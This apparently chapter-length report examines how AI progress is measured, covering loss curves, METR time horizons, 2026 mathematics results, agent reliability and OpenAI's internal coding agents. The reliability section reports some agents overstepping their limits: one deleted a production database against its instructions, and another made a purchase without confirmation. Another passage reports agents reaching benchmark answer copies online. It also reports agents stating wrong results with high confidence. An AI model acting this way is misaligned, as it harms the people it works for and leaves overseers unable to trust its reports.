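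METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of this calculation, and Cotra and colleagues discuss what further data would help interpret the result. The second line covers only about nine months and one company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small, and that it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

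Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so they would naturally improve at predicting code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested a version of this objection on 19 models whose weights anyone can download. The models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which type of text he used. This weakens Ord's objection, although OpenAI's models could differ.

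A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that followed as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the flat stretch before the break. METR's two lines imply that loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from the start of 2024 to November 2026, less than half the recent rate. The drop in loss was real under either explanation, but catching up is a one-time gain, so it would be unwise to extend the steeper line far into the future.

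### Why loss and test scores disagree

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while their ECI score rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026) gives a clearer example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve, which falls over time.

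Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much progress is not reflected in lower loss. Among his 19 models with equal loss, later ones scored about 6.9 ECI points higher for each year between release dates. The best scores among downloadable models rose by about 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast as progress overall.

The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply but the ECI showed no comparable break. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggested that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

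Loss is also a poor guide to what a future model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A model with a loss another 0.1 lower would probably be better, but nobody knows whether it could run a shop.

### The mathematics results of 2026

AI models have also begun to solve problems that no human had solved. These results cannot be explained by test answers leaking into the training data, because no one had found the answers yet.

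In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over an error. In November mathematicians produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI.

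The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Finding a counterexample can be easier than building a theory, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

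New proofs by AI models are good evidence of general ability in one sense. A new proof may require a model to combine distant ideas and keep a long argument consistent, and some of these models are general-purpose systems that people also use for writing and programming. It is hard to argue that such models only repeat what they have read.

But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a computer can check even a whole proof if it is written in a formal language. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, and that tasks that are harder to check may not show the same speed-up.

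Checking also limits the harm from failed attempts, because OpenAI does not have to publish them. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it had nothing to publish on roughly nine out of ten. That is still an impressive record on unsolved problems. A shopkeeper, however, gets only one attempt at each month and cannot discard a bad result.

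The mathematics results therefore matter more under some definitions of AGI than others. They are stronger evidence that AI can automate AI research, much of which also consists of technical problems with measurable results, than that it can do most jobs. Falling loss may be a better sign of broad improvement, since Ivanov found that models that predict code well also tend to predict other text well, but predicting text is still different from doing the work.

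A direct test would be whether progress also sped up on tasks that computers cannot easily grade. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from outside mathematics and programming to its analysis, but few benchmarks of any kind cover enough generations of models to show a change of pace.

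## How long a task can AI complete on its own?

In November 2026, the best public AI models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless stated otherwise). It has no maximum, and most people understand hours more easily than points on an index.

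The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. The calculation leaves out how long the model takes, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. One of the longer tasks, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours.

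METR recruited skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For example, if one person took 30 minutes and another took 2 hours, the length would be the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results as successes or failures. To turn these results into a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

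p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from four hours to eight. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes humans, so its result is in hours.

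*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its results. The two horizons are log₂(59/15), or 1.98, doublings apart. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so β is 1.39/1.98, or about 0.70. For a four-hour task, log₂(59/240) is −2.02, and multiplying by β gives −1.42. The model's chance of success is therefore 1 / (1 + e^1.42), or about 19%, compared with about 98% on a one-minute task.

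These percentages are averages over many tasks of the same length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model at its 50% horizon therefore tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, and a user may not know which tasks are which.

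### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. By March 2025, the best model had reached about an hour. METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months over that period. Kwa and colleagues later estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

METR's tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which METR published in January, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. Cotra reported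 that, of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR stopped adding models to this version of its chart in May.

The update of November 20, 2026, uses new and harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if they doubled every seven months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

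The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, less than half the pace METR reports. This is most likely because the two figures are not comparable, since they come from different tasks and the February estimate was very rough. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours rather than 12, the doubling time would be between four and five months.

Cotra's forecasts show how confusing this can be. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she considered that much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached half of it. But METR's November figure is close to her January prediction.

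### Estimating tasks that are too long to time

METR has the least human data on the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. The obvious reason is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts supplied the lengths of 29% of all 228 tasks because METR had no valid human times for them.

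Such estimates can distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, for which annotators had guessed how long each fix would take. The annotators guessed too low for the easiest fixes, which made weaker models' horizons look shorter than they were and exaggerated the improvement since. The estimated doubling time was about 70 days, half as long as on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

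An error that affects every task equally would do much less harm. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several possible measurement errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as testers typically differ from one another.

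METR also bases its estimates of task length only on successful human attempts. People who gave up or failed would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best testers, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. If METR did, the testers' speed would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the doubling time would be shorter.

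The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the timing. When METR moved to its 228-task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it has no rigid rule for selecting them.

### Is the growth exponential, or faster?

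In METR's data, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than exponentially since 2019, meaning its doubling time has shortened instead of staying constant. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

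The results so far fit a single change of pace around 2024, like the one Epoch AI found in its own index, at least as well as they fit continuous acceleration. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter than the January one, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Continuous acceleration would be alarming, because a steadily shortening doubling time would bring the horizon to any length within a few years.

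A single change of pace might also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the January results, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small share of their total spending, but they can't once it is a large share. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

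Growth may also speed up eventually. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. Very long tasks may also require few new skills. A programmer who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a twelve-month one, whereas somebody who can only find a file has a lot to learn before fixing a bug. If the same is true of AI, each doubling should become easier at some point. Kwa and colleagues also expect automating AI research to speed up growth, though the difficulty of continuing to add computing power could slow it.

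In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to the whole question. He argues that AI ability has no natural unit comparable to degrees of temperature, so whether it grows exponentially depends on the measure used. The ECI illustrates his point, since its best score rises in roughly a straight line while time horizons keep doubling.

Even on METR's scale, equal multiples can represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the existing pattern. Horizons could jump after a modest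 improvement in the models if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, but could equally stall if they are much more difficult.

### When would a model complete a month or a year of work?

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times METR's 27-hour figure, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take a little over nine months. The table extends this calculation from November 20, 2026. For an 80% success rate, the table uses a horizon one-fifth as long, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

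| Software task | Success rate | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 50% | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One month (167 hours) | 80% | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 50% | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 80% | June 2029 | November 2031 |

Using the slower doubling time instead of the faster one delays the one-month date by nine months and the one-year date by 21 months. An error in the starting point matters less. If today's true horizon were shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every date would be about four months later at the faster pace and eight months later at the slower one.

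These dates are earlier than METR's first projection. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continued. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would move that date to around 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven models. So far, the faster trend has been more accurate.

Both columns assume a constant doubling time, though the past seven years give little reason to expect one. The dates for a one-year horizon are especially uncertain because that horizon is more than six doublings beyond any METR has measured.

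### From software tasks to general intelligence

METR chose one month as a milestone partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier proposed the term "one-month AGI" for a system that would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues note that such a system would outperform people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They forecast progress only on software tasks, and say that a model with a one-month horizon on those would not necessarily be a one-month AGI. People who share METR's chart often ignore that distinction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that treat the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

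The sample of tasks favors AI models because each task has clear instructions and an automatic score, and developers have worked hard to train models for this kind of work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine learning problems, which companies had their own reasons to train on. With so few tasks, success on one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably.

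Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both messier and neater tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. However, even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, unlike most real work. The gap in performance may be much larger in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

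Outside software, a time horizon may not mean much. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time and difficulty for AI were barely related, and a 2026 study that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. We therefore can't assume that work such as nursing or running a shop has a meaningful time horizon, or that it would double.

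Unlike employees, METR's testers were also new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the code could finish it in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that it is fairer to compare AI with someone who knows the code, because a business would give the job to that person.

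At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would make up a factor of 5 to 18 in 8 to 15 months. The factor should also shrink on longer projects, because a newcomer who spends a month on a program gets to know it. But a model would have to learn on the job too to keep up, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

METR's trend is most informative about AGI when AGI is defined by the automation of AI research, since many of the tasks come from that work. But programming is only part of that research. Wiblin notes that it takes up a shrinking share of AI company employees' time as models do more of it, and that messier parts of the research could take many years longer to automate.

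### Tests of judgment

METR's November update included some of those messier parts. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

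Both tests are small, and how much the first counts against the models depends on how often human researchers' designs meet the same standard. But both tasks involve telling a good idea from one that merely looks good, a skill that research requires and automatic scoring hardly measures. A model can write an evaluation that runs perfectly but measures nothing of interest. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

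Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can pass without being one that METR would use.

Two verbal grades a year apart cannot give a doubling time, because the step between them might cover most of the distance to a competent researcher or only a small part of it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so anyone who extends the software trend to all AI research has to guess how closely progress in judgment will match it.

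## How reliable are systems that must succeed every time?

A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails about half the time on software tasks of that length. A programmer can accept this failure rate because getting a working program on the second try still saves days of work. But an agent that issues refunds or edits a live database acts before anyone checks the result, so its owner needs to know which jobs it will fail at and how much damage a failure will do.

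An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each get 60% of a shop's jobs right. One always handles stock orders correctly and always gets refunds wrong, while the other has a 60% chance of getting any job right. The owner can use the first agent and do the refunds herself, but she has to check everything the second one does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several capable agents that failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

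### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail at long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* treats an agent rather like a radioactive atom, with the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human working time). If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is:

success = 2^(−t/T)

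Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. We would expect this pattern if tasks consisted of many steps, a mistake at any step could ruin the whole task, and the agent rarely recovered from its mistakes.

For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. The formula puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of about 17% to 25% in METR's measurements. At those ratios, the same model's 80% horizon would be 4.5 to 6.75 hours.

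Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original constant-rate formula. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. Models therefore do better than the constant-rate formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better still.

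The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. For the logistic curve, it assumes the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The last column assumes horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Time until the 99% horizon reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| Logistic | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 24 months |
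| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% and about seventeen at 99%. For this reason, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

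Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate within each kind of task, low for easy kinds and high for hard ones. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones, where its success rate falls slowly. The overall curve therefore flattens even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail during a task.

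Zhao also tested the assumption that a long task is a short task with more steps at the end. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic with 24 or 48 steps, and each long chain began with the same 24 steps as a short one. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model showed a larger drop. In both models, the biggest cause was the longer list of numbers in the instructions. These were small models on an artificial task, but the result is a reason to distrust any formula that predicts success on long tasks by multiplying success rates on short ones.

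### Always, sometimes or never

Ord's formula also does not show whether an agent that fails a task would succeed on another try. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. METR gives the same split for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours.

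Retries help much less when an agent consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at each task, and a perfect checker picks out any correct result. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would complete 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of tasks. Under METR's rule, the agent reliably succeeds at about a third of tasks and reliably fails at another third, so retries help only with the remaining third. If each attempt at those tasks has an independent 50% chance, the overall success rate is 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.875), or about 62.5%. Even unlimited attempts would raise it only to about 67%.

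The same pattern, however, helps someone who needs success every time. Three independent attempts at 50% would all succeed 12.5% of the time, but under METR's rule all three succeed 37.5% of the time. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found a similar advantage in METR's data. For a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs, the task had to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the model's ordinary horizon. If failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have to be four times shorter. If the measured ratio also holds for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to 11 or 12 hours when all four runs must succeed.

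If owners knew in advance which jobs an agent always completes, they could safely leave those to it. Safe delegation therefore depends largely on whether anyone, including the agent, can identify those jobs beforehand.

### Testing agents for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the remaining 26.

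Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. A common strict measure of consistency is the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues instead scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures consistency rather than success. They also measured how much the agent's actions and costs varied between runs.

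To test robustness, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time. The robustness score is accuracy under these conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. To test self-assessment, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task.

Another AI model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how much harm this could do. The group estimated risk by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity. They left this estimate out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

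In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%, their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, and their outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten other agents, presumably because it failed so regularly.

Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

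They conclude that reliability is improving much more slowly than accuracy. The size of the difference depends partly on their scale, because no agent scored below 0.84 for robustness, which keeps the overall scores high and close together. Reliability still lags when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score, but by less. The shortfall in reliability was 0.31 for the worst agent and 0.13 for the best, a reduction of more than half. The error rate fell from 83% for the least accurate agent to 20% for the most accurate, a reduction of about three quarters.

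In *New Paper*, a blog post on their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. But each of these steps need not take long. Under the constant-rate formula, cutting failures tenfold on tasks of a given length takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about two years at the older pace METR measured and one year at the most recent pace.

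The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and none of its models is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Such testing is also hard to do well. While auditing an earlier version of the study, the group found that agents could access GAIA's answers, in some cases by visiting websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The group blocked these routes before publishing the final results.

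### Overconfidence and false statements

An agent's confidence can be accurate on average but useless for deciding what to check. If an agent says it is 80% sure about every refund and gets 80% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which refunds are wrong. Telling them apart requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong.

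Newer models are better calibrated than older ones. On τ-bench, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident, and newer Claude models were only modestly better. The agents were noticeably better calibrated on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident.

Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, has improved less. The researchers measured it by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. Across the two benchmarks, the agents in Princeton's results averaged between 54% and 75%. The most accurate agent got four in five tasks right but tied for last at 54%, so its confidence gave little indication of which tasks it had failed.

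These ratings are evidence about false statements, because an agent that reports a botched refund as almost certainly correct has told its user something untrue. It is less clear how often current models invent facts about the world. GPT-5 earned no points for avoiding invented facts on Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 scale. The Princeton study counted fabrication on GAIA as a rule violation but combined it with others, such as running harmful code, so its scores do not give a separate rate for fabrication. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

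### Retries, checks and teams

Retries work best where checking is cheap and nearly perfect. In mathematics, for example, a failed proof costs only computing time.

With a weaker checker, retries can lead to more wrong results being approved. Suppose a checker approves every correct result but also one wrong result in five, and the agent tries up to three times until it gets an approval. Under METR's rule of thumb, again assuming a 50% chance of success on the middle third of tasks, retries raise the share of tasks that end in a correct result from 50% to 59%, but they also raise the share that end in an approved wrong result from 10% to 21%. Most of these errors come from tasks the agent can never do, because each failed attempt is another chance for a wrong result to be approved.

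An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a checker if it distinguishes correct results from wrong ones only about as well as chance. Taking a majority vote among several attempts removes occasional mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Checking a long task in stages is more promising. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, and the task is divided into ten equal stages. Under the constant-rate formula, the agent has a 93.3% chance of completing each stage. With a perfect check after every stage and up to three independent attempts at each, its chance of completing the whole task rises to 99.7%. Three attempts at the undivided task would raise the chance to only 87.5% and would waste much more work.

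Zhao's experiment partly supports this. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and had to do only the remaining 24 steps, its error rate fell to about the level for a short task. But somebody has to know that the intermediate result is correct, which is hard when the work is a business plan or a negotiation. The 99.7% figure also assumes that failures are independent. If the agent can never do one of the ten stages, further attempts won't help.

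A team of agents could divide the stages of a task among its members. Leaving the checks aside, whether handing over helps depends on how the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, ten agents in sequence have the same 50% chance of success as one. If it falls as an agent proceeds, as a literal reading of Hamilton's curve suggests, each new agent starts again at the riskiest point and the team's chance is only about 17%. If it rises, a team would do better than a single agent. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs points towards a rising risk for several leading models, but it assumes that early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. His own experiments contradict that assumption, so it is still unclear whether handing over helps.

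Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail, so copies of one model probably also fail at most of the same tasks. A different model or a person is more likely than another copy to complete the tasks the first model always fails.

Today, people usually deal with agents' mistakes by reviewing their work, which explains how coding assistants became popular despite their errors. Reviewing also limits how much work an agent saves. For high-stakes work without review, Rabanser and colleagues think agents need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach those rates.

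### How often people fail at the same tasks

People also fail at METR's tasks. In the data Ord examined, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better than AI systems at recovering from mistakes. Ord also points out that the data mix people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer, as mixing easy and hard tasks would.

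Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for people, lower than for the AI models. If a person and a model had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and the model on very short ones.

These figures understate how reliable people are at work, because METR's testers did not know the code and were told to finish as quickly as possible. But the figures still show that many skilled people would not reach a 99% success rate on day-long programming tasks under the same conditions. Definitions of AGI that compare AI with people do not require that rate.

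The way a worker fails, whether human or AI, may matter more than how often. A contractor who gives up after six hours usually tells the client, who loses some time and hires someone else. If an AI agent wrongly reports success, the client has to discover the mistake later, perhaps after building on the faulty work.

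## Why do systems that pass hard tests still struggle with open-ended work?

OpenAI's researchers now give much of their daily work to coding agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A month later, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. Both figures are about technical work, much of it programming, but METR picked tasks that a program can score, while OpenAI's agents had to do whatever its researchers needed.

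### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The 46% figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. The September edition explains the basic method, which OpenAI has since updated. OpenAI starts from real sessions in which members of its research organization use coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

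In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even the real tasks it kept may lean towards work that is easy to check. For example, it is usually clear whether a bug fix worked, but much less clear whether a proposed experiment was a good idea.

On tasks of four to eight hours, unassisted success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. That seems hard to square with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The difference is that the intern works under human direction. Over the six months before that announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. (Fortune (2026) describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, but the hours are estimates of human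 time.)

Success also varied by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Some of the remaining 75% of inference and serving tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in, though Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats them all as failures.

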